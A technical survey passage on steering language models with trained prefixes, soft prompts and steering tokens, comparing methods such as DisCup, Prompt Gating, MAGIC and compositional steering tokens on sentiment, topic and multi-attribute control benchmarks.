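The last two rows differ only in the discriminative loss. Adding it raised negative sentiment by about 15 points and DBPedia topics by about 34, and cut toxicity by 30. The effect on DBPedia is probably so large because each prefix has to distinguish its topic from 13 others. Without the discriminative loss, prefixes were of doubtful value for sentiment, because the written instruction did better on negative text and almost as well on positive text. However, the instruction did not reduce toxicity at all.

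The discriminative loss had little effect on perplexity except on DBPedia, where perplexity rose from 25 to 35. Perplexity more than doubled in the toxicity test, but most of that increase also occurred with ordinary prefixes.

Contrastive prefixes controlled sentiment better than PPLM, mainly for negative sentiment, and were much faster. A completion took 0.64 seconds, compared with 11.2 for PPLM, 0.96 for GeDi and 0.51 for the unsteered model. GeDi had the highest relevance scores, but on sentiment its perplexity was seven to ten times that of the prefixes. The test may have been unfair to GeDi, because its developers had evaluated sentiment on prompts of at least 150 characters, while the prompts here averaged 11.8.

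The method also worked with very little data. With 24 examples per attribute, the prefixes scored 66.9% on negative sentiment, 81.3% on positive sentiment and 80.6% on DBPedia topics. On AGNews they scored 81.5%, but perplexity rose from 23 to 56. Toxicity did not improve steadily with more data, measuring 18.8% with 24 examples, 31.1% with 1,000 and 21.7% with the full set. Qian and colleagues used one random seed, so part of this variation may be due to chance.

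Crowd workers ranked the sentiment methods differently from the classifier, which had put GeDi well ahead. In 100 comparisons, with three workers each, they chose the contrastive prefixes as the best fit for the sentiment 34% of the time, the written instruction 29%, GeDi 21% and PPLM 16%. The prefixes' five-point lead over the instruction could easily be chance. For language, the workers preferred the written instruction 38% of the time, PPLM 24%, the prefixes 22% and GeDi 16%, even though the prefixes had the lowest perplexity of the four.

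In the topic test, by contrast, GeDi led on topic relevance with 49%, ahead of the prefixes with 34% and the instruction with 17%. The prefixes led on language quality with 54%, although the instruction had lower perplexity. Qian and colleagues found that the instruction made GPT-2 repeat itself, which lowers perplexity but annoys readers.

### Film talk in unrelated texts

A contrastively trained prefix can still reproduce other features of its training data. When Qian and colleagues asked for a negative continuation of "The book", the model soon began writing about a film. A word such as "film" is about as likely in positive IMDb reviews as in negative ones, so it hardly affects the discriminative loss, but the language-model loss makes it more likely under both prefixes.

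*DisCup* (Zhang and Song, 2022) measured this problem for soft prompts. Zhang and Song trained a positive and a negative soft prompt for GPT-2 large on film reviews, then checked the generated texts for ten film-related words, such as "movie" or "director". At least one of these words appeared in 69.6% of the positive texts and 56.6% of the negative texts, although the text prompts came from general web pages. For example, the model continued a prompt about a team "on its way to" something with a comment on a film's budget.

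DisCup, their method, avoids this by no longer using the next word of the review as the training target. At each position in a training text, the software does the following:

1. It runs the frozen model without the soft prompt and keeps the 70 to 110 most likely next tokens as candidates.
2. It adds each candidate to the text so far and has a classifier estimate the probability that the result has the desired attribute.
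3. It adjusts the soft prompt so that candidates with high estimates become more likely and candidates with low estimates less likely.

The loss for one position is

$$L=-\sum_{c}s_c\log p(c\mid x_{<t},P)-\sum_{c}s'_c\log\bigl(1-p(c\mid x_{<t},P)\bigr)$$

where $P$ is the soft prompt and $c$ runs over the candidates. The weights $s_c$ come from a softmax over the classifier's estimates, and $s'_c$ from a softmax over one minus those estimates. The first sum rewards desirable candidates, and the second, called the unlikelihood term, penalizes undesirable ones. A very low temperature exaggerates small differences. At 0.01, two candidates with estimates of 0.90 and 0.88 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12.

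Since the candidates come from the frozen model, they include film words only where those words were already likely enough under that model. The share of texts with film words dropped to about 3%, the same level as GeDi's. Control also improved on neutral prompts, where positive sentiment rose from 78.1% with an ordinary soft prompt to 95.0%, and negative from 73.2% to 93.6%. But perplexity rose moderately, from about 39 to 47.

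Prompts with the opposite sentiment to the target were harder. When the prompt was negative and the target positive, an ordinary soft prompt succeeded 40.9% of the time and DisCup 65.0%. Without the unlikelihood term, which penalizes undesirable words, DisCup reached only 49.9%, so the penalty matters most when the prompt itself makes those words likely. GeDi succeeded 26.8% of the time and DExperts 36.4%. DExperts adds the predictions of a model fine-tuned on desirable text and subtracts those of one fine-tuned on undesirable text.

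DisCup's main result has held up well. Lorandi and Belz ran DisCup on the same neutral prompts and measured 92.2%, compared with the original 94.3%. This was the smallest change among the eight pairs of scores they compared. Across their four sets of prompts, DisCup averaged 91.5%, GeDi 91.2% and PPLM 73.8%. DisCup was also the fastest, taking half a second per text, compared with 2.8 seconds for GeDi and 37 for PPLM.

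Lorandi and Belz did not find DisCup more fluent than GeDi. They measured a perplexity of 118 for DisCup and 99 for GeDi, whereas Zhang and Song had reported about 47 and 131. The two systems scored almost the same on a second fluency measure, which corrects for rare words.

Lorandi and Belz also gave written instructions to two larger chat models. Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, scored 90.7% on sentiment, and Falcon, with 40 billion, scored 79.8%. A soft prompt thus brought GPT-2 large, with 774 million parameters, to the level of a model about 90 times its size. Both chat models date from 2023, so the comparison is of little help in choosing between a soft prompt and a written instruction today.

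### Subtracting what the training texts have in common

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation*, took a different approach to the same problem. They call the labelled property of a dataset its explicit attribute and any unlabelled tendency an implicit attribute. In IMDb, sentiment is explicit. Topic is implicit, and a topic classifier assigns up to 98% of the reviews to science and technology, the closest of its categories. (It has none for films.)

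Their method trains two ordinary prefixes. The specific prefix uses only the texts with the desired attribute, such as the positive reviews, while the general prefix uses the whole dataset. During generation, the software runs the model once with each prefix and combines the logits:

$$p(x_t)=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(\alpha z^{\text{specific}}-(\alpha-1)z^{\text{general}}\bigr)$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 2. If "film" has a logit of 5 with both prefixes, its combined logit is 2 × 5 − 5 = 5. If "excellent" has a logit of 4 with the specific prefix and 2 with the general one, its combined logit is 2 × 4 − 2 = 6, so it ranks above "film". To protect fluency, the software first discards tokens that are unlikely under the specific prefix.

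On GPT-2 medium, an ordinary prefix scored 71.9% for sentiment. Contrastive training alone raised this to 78.7%, subtracting a general prefix alone raised it to 80.3%, and using both raised it to 89.0%. The combined gain of 17 points is slightly more than the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the two techniques correct different faults. Perplexity stayed between 20 and 23 for all four versions. GeDi scored 97.3%, but with a perplexity of 127.

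On topics, the technique made little difference. The combined version scored 86.7%, compared with 85.8% for contrastive training alone.

The subtraction removed only part of the text about film. Some remained because a word that both prefixes favour equally, such as "film", keeps its raised logit and loses probability only to words that the specific prefix favours more. Ma and colleagues measure an implicit attribute by how far its score lies from 50%. The science and technology score was 40.6 points away with an ordinary prefix and 34.8 points away with the general prefix subtracted. DisCup does better here because it never trains the soft prompt to predict film words. It is also faster, because subtraction runs the model twice per token, which almost doubled the time per text from 1.3 to 2.5 seconds.

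### Training on the model's own output

DisCup's classifier judges one candidate token at a time, given an existing text. In *Plug and Play with Prompts* (Ajwani, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the classifier judges whole continuations that the model generates during training. GPT-2 large receives a soft prompt and an opening phrase and generates a fixed number of tokens, then a smaller GPT-2 classifies the style of the result. Training adjusts the soft prompt using the gradient of the classifier's loss.

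Here too, choosing a token would block the gradient, so the software passes on a weighted average of all token embeddings. The weights come from a softmax with a very low temperature, which gives nearly all the weight to the top token. Both models must have the same vocabulary because the same weights are used to average each model's token embeddings.

With this loss alone, the text soon became incoherent. Ajwani and colleagues therefore added a fluency loss, which penalizes differences between the model's predictions with and without the soft prompt. For a film-review style, this lowered perplexity from 60 to 25 and raised style accuracy from 35.4% to 61.5%.

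Ajwani and colleagues trained their soft prompts on only 480 opening phrases, and they emphasize that a few hundred examples are enough. But the classifier first needed labelled text, from 4,000 comments for toxicity to 96,000 sentences for formality, so the method saves data only if a suitable classifier already exists.

Their best scores also need care. They report 92.7% on the film-review style, well above GeDi's 70.3%, but for this score they generated three continuations per phrase and kept the best. With a single continuation, the score was 61.5%. They say they selected by fluency and variety, which would not normally raise style accuracy by 31 points. If a phrase counted as a success whenever any of three independent continuations had the right style, the expected score would be 94%, close to what they report. The single-continuation scores are therefore the safer comparison. On those,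 GeDi did better on three of the four styles, though with much higher perplexity:

| Style | Soft prompt, one continuation | Soft prompt, best of three | GeDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 61.5 | 92.7 | 70.3 |
| Yelp-review sentiment | 57.3 | 91.7 | 60.4 |
| Formality | 82.3 | 88.5 | 76.0 |
| Toxicity | 58.9 | 79.2 | 80.2 |

### One embedding learned from definitions

All these methods learn an attribute from texts that have it or lack it, whereas *Concept Tokens* (Sastre and Rosá, 2026) uses definitions. It adds one new token to the vocabulary of a frozen model and replaces every mention of a concept in a set of definitions with that token. Training adjusts only the token's embedding, using the ordinary language-model loss, so that it helps to predict all the definitions. The result is a soft prompt of a single virtual token, which a user can place anywhere in a written instruction.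 The user can also tell the model not to do what the token stands for, so one vector can steer in both directions without a second set of examples.

Sastre and Rosá tested this on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One concept was recasting, in which a language teacher repeats a pupil's faulty sentence in correct form without pointing out the error. The model played the teacher and replied to 306 answers by Uruguayan schoolchildren, 215 of which contained mistakes.

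| Instruction | Recast a faulty answer | Corrected a faultless answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.3% | 7.7% |
| "Recasting" by name | 16.7% | 70.3% |
| Full definitions in the prompt | 94.0% | 90.1% |
| Concept token | 62.3% | 53.9% |
| Concept token, negated | 20.5% | 2.2% |

The token conveyed the technique much better than the technique's name, which mostly led the model to correct mistakes openly. The full definitions produced the most recasts but also made the model neglect its other instructions. With the definitions, it asked a follow-up question in 63.1% of its replies, compared with 98.0% with the token.

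The token for hallucination, meaning false statements presented as facts, was less useful. Sastre and Rosá trained it on 20 paragraphs about hallucinations and asked the model 1,000 factual questions. Negating the token reduced false answers from 28.7% to 21.9%, but correct answers also fell, from 25.1% to 17.6%, because the model declined to answer more often. The prompt "Do not generate hallucinations" reduced false answers further, to 19.1%, but also reduced correct ones. A concept token seems most useful when the model does not respond well to the ordinary word.

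The embedding also stores themes better than facts. After training on a long article about an invented tower in Montevideo, the model could write jokes and analogies about it, but often got the tower's height and dates wrong.

### Do prefixes control too weakly?

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that prefix methods need few parameters and little time but object that they "lack of control strength". Their own method, LiFi, puts adapters into the frozen model and sets their strength according to a classifier's scores. They compared its attribute relevance, in percent, with that of DisCup on GPT-2 medium:

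| Test | DisCup | LiFi |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt to positive | 83.7 | 99.2 |
| Neutral prompt to negative | 85.3 | 97.8 |
| Positive prompt to negative | 34.2 | 85.9 |
| Negative prompt to positive | 26.9 | 88.4 |
| AGNews topics, average | 54.5 | 91.2 |

The objection does not apply to prefixes in general when the attribute is a topic. Shi and colleagues tested only one prefix method, DisCup, which Zhang and Song had designed and tested for sentiment and toxicity. In almost the same test, the contrastive prefixes of Qian and colleagues scored 91.6% on AGNews, the same as LiFi. Both groups used GPT-2 medium, 20 prompts from the PPLM experiments, and a classifier trained on half of the dataset. The prefixes also had a lower perplexity than LiFi (23 against 41).

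The objection is partly right for sentiment on neutral prompts. Shi and colleagues suggest that DisCup did worse in their tests because they used a smaller base model. Lorandi and Belz's rerun supports this, since DisCup scored 92.2% there with GPT-2 large. On GPT-2 medium, Ma and colleagues got 89.0% by combining contrastive training with a general prefix. Prior CTG, also based on prefix-tuning, averaged 92.6% on GPT-2 medium in Lorandi and Belz's tests, slightly more than any other system there. All three scores are below LiFi's, but the exact gap is uncertain because the prompts and classifiers differed.

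The strongest evidence for the objection comes from results on prompts with the opposite sentiment. Even with the larger model, DisCup reached only 65.0% and 68.8% in Zhang and Song's tests, about 20 points below LiFi with the smaller model. LiFi's lead may come partly from extra data, since it also trained on 50,000 unlabelled film reviews and improved steadily as more were added. DisCup can use unlabelled text too, but its results levelled off at around 5,000 samples, so more reviews might not have helped it much.

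LiFi's high scores may also come partly from changing the sentiment by turning the text into a film review, an effect Shi and colleagues did not measure. LiFi does this in three of the four sentiment examples they print. "The worst of it all", for instance, becomes praise for a romantic comedy. A classifier counts this as a success, but a user who wanted a positive text on the original subject would not.

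## 2021 to 2026: controlling several attributes at once

Users often want to control both the sentiment and the topic of a text, for example to get a negative review about business. This combines an attribute from the sentiment aspect with one from the topic aspect. A developer could train a prefix on negative reviews about business, but texts labelled for both aspects are scarce. Film reviews usually come with a sentiment label and news articles with a topic label. The number of prefixes would also grow quickly, since two sentiments and 14 topics already make 28 combinations. The alternative is to train vectors for each attribute separately and combine them when generating text. This needs only datasets labelled for a single aspect, but vectors that work well alone often interfere with each other when combined.

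### Attribute vectors added to a task prefix

The problem does not arise if every training text already has all the labels it needs. Clive, Cao and Rei (2021), in *CONTROL PREFIXES for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation*, worked with datasets of this kind. Their method trains one prefix for the task as a whole and a "control prefix" for each attribute. At every layer, the software puts both in front of the text's own keys and values:

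$$K''=[C_K;\,P_K;\,K],\qquad V''=[C_V;\,P_V;\,V]$$

Here $P$ is the task prefix, $C$ is the control prefix for the label of the current text, and $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values of the text itself. The task prefix learns from every example, while each control prefix learns only from examples with its label. For the business review, the task prefix would learn how to write reviews, and two control prefixes would learn the labels "negative" and "business". Training all three jointly on texts with both labels would teach them to work together.

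Clive and colleagues used up to four attributes at once. For text simplification, they computed the labels from the training texts, including the ratio of the simplified sentence's length to the original's. On a scale from 0 to 100 for simplification quality, an ordinary prefix scored 40.1 and control prefixes scored 43.6, about the same as a fully fine-tuned model with control codes. Much of this gain probably came from choosing a length ratio that suited the test data. Elsewhere the gains were small. On WebNLG, adding the topic category raised the BLEU score from 61.7 to 61.9. These tests measured how well the model did the task, not how reliably it produced a requested sentiment or topic.

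Control prefixes can sometimes handle a label that is missing from the training data. For WebNLG categories that were not in the training data, the software used the control prefix of the training category with the most similar name. For "Athlete", it used the "SportsTeam" prefix. But this does not help when a combination of labels is missing, such as negative and business.

### Joining separately trained prefixes

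Qian and colleagues tried the simplest way to combine two attributes without training texts labelled for both. They trained sentiment prefixes on Amazon reviews and topic prefixes on DBPedia, each set with its own discriminative loss. To generate text, they put one prefix from each set in the cache, forming a joint prefix of 20 positions.

The attention formula shows what happens when two prefixes share a cache. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be the totals of the exponentiated scores for the two prefixes and $B$ the total for the text. The output of an attention head is then

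$$\frac{A_1\,o_1+A_2\,o_2+B\,o_{\text{text}}}{A_1+A_2+B}$$

where $o_1$, $o_2$ and $o_{\text{text}}$ are the averages that the head would compute over each part alone. In the earlier example, a single prefix position with a score of 1 got 58% of the attention, and the text got 42%. If a second prefix with the same score joins it, each prefix gets 37%, and the text's share falls to 27%. The next layer then computes its queries from a mixture that neither prefix encountered in training. The order of the prefixes has no effect, because a sum does not depend on order, and Qian and colleagues found no effect in their tests either.

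They scored sentiment and topic separately, in percent:

| Method | Negative | Topic | Perplexity | Positive | Topic | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 58.5 | 7.2 | 14.1 | 41.5 | 7.2 | 14.1 |
| Written instruction | 75.1 | 44.1 | 18.3 | 66.7 | 43.6 | 18.3 |
| Joined prefixes | 66.0 | 64.9 | 18.2 | 81.8 | 71.2 | 16.8 |
| Semi-supervised prefixes | 81.2 | 76.9 | 41.3 | 88.9 | 73.1 | 38.5 |

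Joining the prefixes worked fairly well for topics, which had reached 90.3% with a topic prefix alone. For negative sentiment, the joined prefixes scored only 7.5 points higher than no steering, and lower than the written instruction.

Separate scores also don't show how often a text meets both requirements. With 66.0% of texts negative and 64.9% on topic, anywhere from 30.9% to 64.9% could be both, depending on how much the failures overlap.

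Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Extensible Plug-and-Play Method for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, measured the interference directly. They compared the model's internal vectors under two prefixes trained apart with those under two prefixes trained together on doubly labelled restaurant reviews:

$$\text{interference}\approx\lVert H(x,\hat\phi_1,\hat\phi_2)-H(x,\tilde\phi_1,\tilde\phi_2)\rVert$$

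Here $H$ is the output of a layer for the input $x$, $\hat\phi$ marks the prefixes trained separately, and $\tilde\phi$ those trained together. The difference grew with each layer that contained trained vectors. When Huang and colleagues combined ordinary prefixes for sentiment and type of cuisine, sentiment accuracy fell from 84.8% to 47.5%, no better than guessing between positive and negative. Perplexity rose from 22 to 147. Soft prompts lost much less sentiment accuracy, but a single soft prompt had reached only 54.1%.

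### Learning from partly labelled texts

In the last row of the table, Qian and colleagues trained the sentiment and topic prefixes together, although no text had both labels. They treated each text as partly labelled. An Amazon review has a sentiment label, and an encoder estimates which topic prefix fits it. A DBPedia text has a topic label, and the encoder estimates the sentiment. The loss combines the language-model and discriminative losses with a third term that trains the encoder on the labels it does have:

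$$L=\omega_1L_{LM}+\omega_2L_d+\omega_3L_{enc},\qquad L_{enc}=-\log q(z_{\text{sup}}=y\mid x)$$

The variable $z_{\text{sup}}$ is the choice of prefix in the labelled aspect, and $y$ is the correct prefix. Training began with 80,000 steps for the encoder alone, so that its predictions would be useful once the prefixes depended on them. The next 80,000 steps used all three terms.

Joint training raised negative sentiment by 15 points and the accompanying topic relevance score by 12. After joint training, at least 58.1% of the texts must have had both attributes. Perplexity more than doubled, from 18 to 41, though Qian and colleagues say that this did not sacrifice too much linguistic quality. Without the encoder term, topic relevance rose further, to 86.1%, but perplexity reached 78.

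Results also varied widely between combinations. *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) tested semi-supervised prefixes on film reviews and AGNews topics. Used one at a time, the prefixes scored 88.4% for negative sentiment and 93.5% for business. For negative business texts, the scores fell to 56.0% and 79.2%. For positive business texts, the sentiment score was 87.4%, but the business score fell to 41.7%.

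### Searching for texts where the attributes overlap

Gu and colleagues blame these failures on how the methods combine attributes. They describe a prefix as pushing the model toward the center of all texts with its attribute. Combining two prefixes then pushes the model toward a point between the two centers, where few texts may have both attributes. For example, if negative texts lie at 0, 0, 0 and 8 on a line and business texts lie at 9, 10, 10 and 11, the centers are 2 and 10, and the midpoint is 6, where there are no texts. A better target is between 8 and 9, where an unusual negative text lies close to a business text.

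Their method searches for such places in three steps:

1. An encoder turns every training text into a point in a shared space. A small network turns each point into a prefix, and the frozen model has to reproduce the text with it.
2. To combine attributes, the software starts from a point in this space, finds the $K$ nearest training texts for each requested attribute, moves to their weighted average and repeats.
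3. The network turns the final point into a prefix, which the model uses like any other.

The movement in the second step is

$$h^{s+1}=\frac{\sum_t\omega_t\,\mathrm{mean}\bigl(\text{the }K\text{ points of attribute }t\text{ nearest to }h^{s}\bigr)}{\sum_t\omega_t}$$

where $h^s$ is the current position and $\omega_t$ is the weight of attribute $t$. In the example above, a search that starts at 6 with $K=1$ and equal weights finds the negative text at 8 and the business text at 9. It moves to 8.5 and stays there.

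Two further losses shape the space. A classification loss separates the attributes within one aspect, such as negative and positive sentiment. An aspect-gap loss pulls the centers of different datasets together, because film reviews and news articles would otherwise form separate groups that do not overlap. Removing only the classification loss lowered the average score over sentiment, topic and non-toxicity from 87.4% to 62.3%, while removing only the aspect-gap loss lowered it to 80.9%.

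Varying the number of neighbors tests whether the search matters. The best setting was 200. With 5,000, the software averages over all the texts with each attribute, so it ends up back at the midpoint between the centers. The average score then dropped to 75.5%, slightly below the 77.2% that joined prefixes scored in the same tests. Results were unstable with very few neighbors because single odd texts had too much influence.

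For negative business texts, the method scored 99.9% on sentiment and 96.7% on topic. These figures are probably average classifier probabilities, since 99.9% is not a possible share of the 175 texts in each combination. For positive business texts, it scored 87.6% on sentiment and 91.7% on topic, more than double the topic score of the semi-supervised prefixes. For negative texts about world news, it scored higher than those prefixes on sentiment (69.7% against 65.5%) but lower on topic (71.7% against 80.6%). Its perplexity was 28, slightly lower than with semi-supervised prefixes, and human judges rated its texts as more fluent, at 3.69 against 2.26 out of 5.

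The search needs many training texts because it can only find overlaps that the data contain. To add a new aspect, a developer has to retrain the encoder and the prefix network on all the data.

### Adding an attribute without retraining the others

One way to avoid retraining is to keep the prefixes out of each other's way. Ma and colleagues, who subtract a general prefix to remove what the training texts have in common, extended their method to several attributes by running the model separately for each one and adding up the logits:

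$$p(x_t)=\mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(\sum_i\bigl(\alpha z_i^{\text{specific}}-(\alpha-1)z_i^{\text{general}}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

For a negative review about business, the negative prefix and the business prefix never share a cache, so neither takes attention from the other. A word gets a high probability if the two attributes together favor it. The method averaged 86.5% over sentiment, topic and non-toxicity, compared with 87.0% for the distributional method. It did better on topics (88.0% against 84.7%) and worse on sentiment (77.8% against 85.7%). A developer can add an attribute by training only its own prefixes, but each attribute adds two runs of the model for every token, so three attributes take six runs, while joined prefixes take one.

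Tailor, a 2022 method, combines soft prompts in a single run but keeps them from drawing on each other. During training, each soft prompt is alone in front of the text. When two are joined, the later one can draw on the earlier one and also has a different position. According to Huang and colleagues, Tailor changes the attention rules to block this sharing and adjusts the soft prompts' position numbers to match training more closely. In their tests on restaurant reviews, combining two attributes lowered Tailor's accuracy by 8 points on sentiment and 10 on topic. Ordinary prefixes lost 37 points on sentiment, but plain soft prompts lost only 6 on sentiment and 9 on topic, so it is unclear how much Tailor's changes reduce the interference. Tailor was clearly more accurate than plain soft prompts, at 80.7% for sentiment and 68.7% for topic against 48.3% and 48.1%. Huang and colleagues argue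 that vectors at the input layer alone offer too little control, so they looked for a way to use every layer without the interference that ordinary prefixes cause.

Their method, Prompt Gating, trains vectors at the input and adds more at each layer, but it adds them after the attention calculation, where vectors for different attributes do not interact directly. A trained gate then scales the result:

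$$\tilde A_P=\sigma(G)\odot(A_P+P)$$

$A_P$ is the attention output at the virtual tokens, $P$ is the trained vector for that layer, and $G$ is a set of trained numbers that $\sigma$ converts to gate values between 0 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ denotes element-by-element multiplication. If the attention output is 3, the trained number is 1 and the gate is 0.2, the result is 0.2 × (3 + 1) = 0.8, instead of 4 without the gate.

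The theoretical argument for the gate is a proof that interference between prefixes always exceeds a minimum, which grows with the size of the trained vectors' effect. But lowering this minimum does not guarantee less interference, so the case for the gate depends on the experiments. In these, removing the function that keeps the gates between 0 and 1 reduced sentiment accuracy from 84.8% to 76.5% and topic accuracy from 75.0% to 61.0%.

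Gating scored higher than Tailor. It also scored higher than the distributional method, which got 77.5% and 67.0% on these reviews. But combining two attributes lowered gating's scores slightly more than Tailor's, by an average of 9.5 points compared with 9.0. Gating still scored higher because its vectors were more effective before they were combined, as expected from the argument for using every layer.

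The practical advantage of gating is that adding an attribute takes less training. When Huang and colleagues added tense (past or present), gating needed 6.3 more hours of training, while the distributional method had to start again, which took 30.1 hours. Gating scored 76.9% on sentiment, 62.7% on topic and 62.2% on tense, about 9 points more on average than the distributional method. Adding tense lowered gating's topic accuracy by 12 points, though, so each new attribute can still weaken the others. A fourth requirement, that the text contain given keywords, took another two hours of training and barely affected the first three, but the texts contained only 54.5% of the keywords.

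### When some combinations are rare

All these methods learn each aspect from its own dataset, but the texts also have unlabelled attributes. For example, business news is often negative because it covers inflation and losses. A business prefix can therefore learn to steer the model toward negative text, which helps with a negative review but hurts with a positive one. Liu, Liu and colleagues tried to correct this imbalance in *Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation with Disentangled Counterfactual Augmentation* (2024). Their method, MAGIC, builds on the shared space of Gu and colleagues and adds artificial points for rare combinations of attributes.

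It first uses a classifier to label the sentiment of the news articles. Two small networks then split the encoding of each article into a topic part and a sentiment part, which add up to its point in the space:

$$Z=h^{\text{topic}}+h^{\text{sentiment}},\qquad \bar Z=h^{\text{topic}}+h^{\text{opposite sentiment}}$$

To create a point for positive business news, the software keeps the topic part of a negative business article and replaces its sentiment part with that of a positive article. The resulting counterfactual point, $\bar Z$, represents an article that might have existed but is not in the data.

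This works only if neither part carries information about the other, and two losses enforce that. The first swaps an article's sentiment part for that of another article with the same sentiment but a different topic, and requires the model to reproduce the original article. This would be harder if the sentiment part also carried topic information. The second requires a counterfactual point to lie close to the average of the real points with the same combination. Removing either loss cut the average score from 92.6% to below 85%.

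During training, MAGIC uses the artificial points and extra sampling of rare combinations to help balance the space. During generation, it adds artificial points for the requested combination before searching for an overlap. Without the points added during generation, the average score was much lower, at 86.9%.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on the data of Gu and colleagues, which they treat as balanced, and on a version in which 70% of the articles on each topic were negative. The table gives the sentiment and topic scores for business texts, in percent:

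| Method | Negative, balanced | Positive, balanced | Negative, 7:3 | Positive, 7:3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailor | 90.7 / 76.6 | 30.0 / 65.4 | 98.8 / 70.2 | 32.1 / 44.6 |
| Distributional method | 99.9 / 96.7 | 87.6 / 91.7 | 94.8 / 67.7 | 53.1 / 49.4 |
| MAGIC | 99.3 / 91.5 | 84.0 / 68.0 | 98.2 / 93.4 | 86.9 / 64.8 |

MAGIC's scores hardly changed when positive articles became rare, while the distributional method lost over 30 points on both measures for positive business texts. Imbalance may not explain the whole loss, because the distributional method's topic score also fell by 29 points for negative business texts, which had become more common. Its scores on balanced data are identical to those Gu and colleagues published, so part of the difference may come from comparing old results with a new run.

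Counterfactual points helped less on balanced data. The distributional method did better on both business combinations, and MAGIC averaged 92.9% over all eight combinations, barely above the 92.2% of PriorControl, a 2023 successor to the distributional method. MAGIC's perplexity was also higher, at 55 against 30. Its main advantage is therefore on unbalanced data.

Liu and colleagues also gave the task to a June 2023 version of ChatGPT, with a written instruction and three example texts for each attribute. It averaged 92.5%, almost the same as MAGIC on the unbalanced data. ChatGPT was better at sentiment and its texts had less than half the perplexity, while MAGIC was better at topics and used a much smaller model, GPT-2 medium. But a user with access to a chat model could get the same control without labelled datasets or training, so researchers proposing newer methods have to show that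 trained vectors offer some benefit over a written instruction.

### One vector per instruction and a trained "and"

Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens*, made that comparison. They start from written instructions and turn each one into a steering token, which is a soft prompt of a single virtual token. The software puts it after the user's question. To combine two behaviors, it places a separately trained "and" vector between their tokens:

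$$[E_x,\ e_1,\ e_{\text{and}},\ e_2]$$

$E_x$ holds the embeddings of the question, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the tokens for two behaviors, such as answering in Spanish and using 10 to 50 words. Earlier methods were designed to keep the vectors from interacting, but this one trains a vector to make them interact usefully.

Training a behavior token is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. Here both are the same frozen model with different inputs. One copy, the teacher, receives the question with the written instruction, and the other, the student, receives the question with the token. Both process the same answer, and training adjusts the token to make their predictions for each next word as similar as possible:

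$$L_{dist}=\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P(y\mid x,I_b)\,\Vert\,P(y\mid x,e_b)\bigr)$$

Here $I_b$ is the instruction for behavior $b$, and KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how much two distributions differ. A temperature of 10 flattens both distributions, so the token has to match the teacher's probabilities for unlikely words as well as for the most likely one. Each token starts as the average embedding of the words in its instruction. Radevski and colleagues used ten wordings of every instruction so that the token would capture the meaning rather than a particular phrasing. They trained each token on 50,000 examples.

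They then froze the behavior tokens and trained the "and" vector in the same way. The teacher received two written instructions, and the student received two tokens with "and" between them. Because the behavior tokens could no longer change, training had to find a single "and" vector that worked for many pairs.

An orthogonality term keeps this vector from becoming a copy of a behavior token. It adds up the squared cosines of the angles between the "and" vector and each behavior token:

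$$L_{orth}=\sum_b\left(\frac{e_{\text{and}}\cdot e_b}{\lVert e_{\text{and}}\rVert\,\lVert e_b\rVert}\right)^2,\qquad L=L_{dist}+0.5\,L_{orth}$$

A cosine is 0 for vectors at right angles and 1 for vectors that point the same way. With two behavior tokens and cosines of 0.3 and −0.1, the squared cosines sum to 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, which adds 0.05 to the loss. After training, the token for French was closest to the word "French" in the vocabulary, while the "and" vector was not close to any word.

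Each of the 15 behaviors set the answer's language, length in words, letter case or number of sentences. Radevski and colleagues left four of them out when training the "and" vector: German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences. Each of these four had its own behavior token, but the "and" vector had never connected any of them to another behavior, nor had it connected three behaviors at once.

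### Steering tokens against other methods

An answer counted as correct only if it met every requirement, which is stricter than scoring each attribute separately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter chat model. "New" combinations include at least one of the four behaviors left out of training.

| Method | Familiar pairs | New pairs | Familiar triples | New triples |
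|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Steering tokens without "and" | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Steering tokens with the ordinary word "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 47.1 |
| Steering tokens with the trained "and" | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Steering tokens and instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |
| Merged LoRA adapters | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |
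| Activation steering | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The trained "and" added 15 points on new pairs and 26 on new triples compared with putting the tokens next to each other, and it did better than the ordinary word "and". Written instructions also scored much lower on the new combinations, although that method involved no training on the familiar ones. Some new combinations are inherently harder. For example, title case is difficult to apply in German, which capitalizes all its nouns.

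The comparison with LoRA is informative because the adapters had the same training data and objective as the prefixes. Radevski and colleagues trained one adapter per behavior and merged them by dropping a random part of each adapter's weights and averaging the rest. Merging worked for familiar pairs of behaviors but much less well for new ones, so changes to the weights seem to interfere with each other, as prefixes do.

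The comparison with activation steering is much less informative because the steered answers were barely usable. Another language model rated them 1.1 out of 5 for quality. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, computed from the difference between activations with and without a behavior. Earlier work had already found that such vectors enforce checkable constraints poorly unless the prompt also contains the instruction.

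The orthogonality term made little difference when the "and" vector started at zero, as it normally does. At a weight of 0.5, the term raised accuracy on new pairs by about two points, which could be chance, since weights of 0.25 and 1.0 gave worse results than leaving the term out. The gain was larger when the vector started from the embedding of the word "and", with accuracy on new pairs rising from 55.2% to 70.8% on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.

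### Which gains remain over written instructions

On Qwen3-8B, steering tokens beat written instructions by about five points on new combinations and were level on familiar ones. Radevski and colleagues repeated the test on seven other models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for new pairs and new triples:

| Model | Instructions | Steering tokens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.9 / 55.6 | 69.1 / 60.7 | 69.2 / 58.0 |
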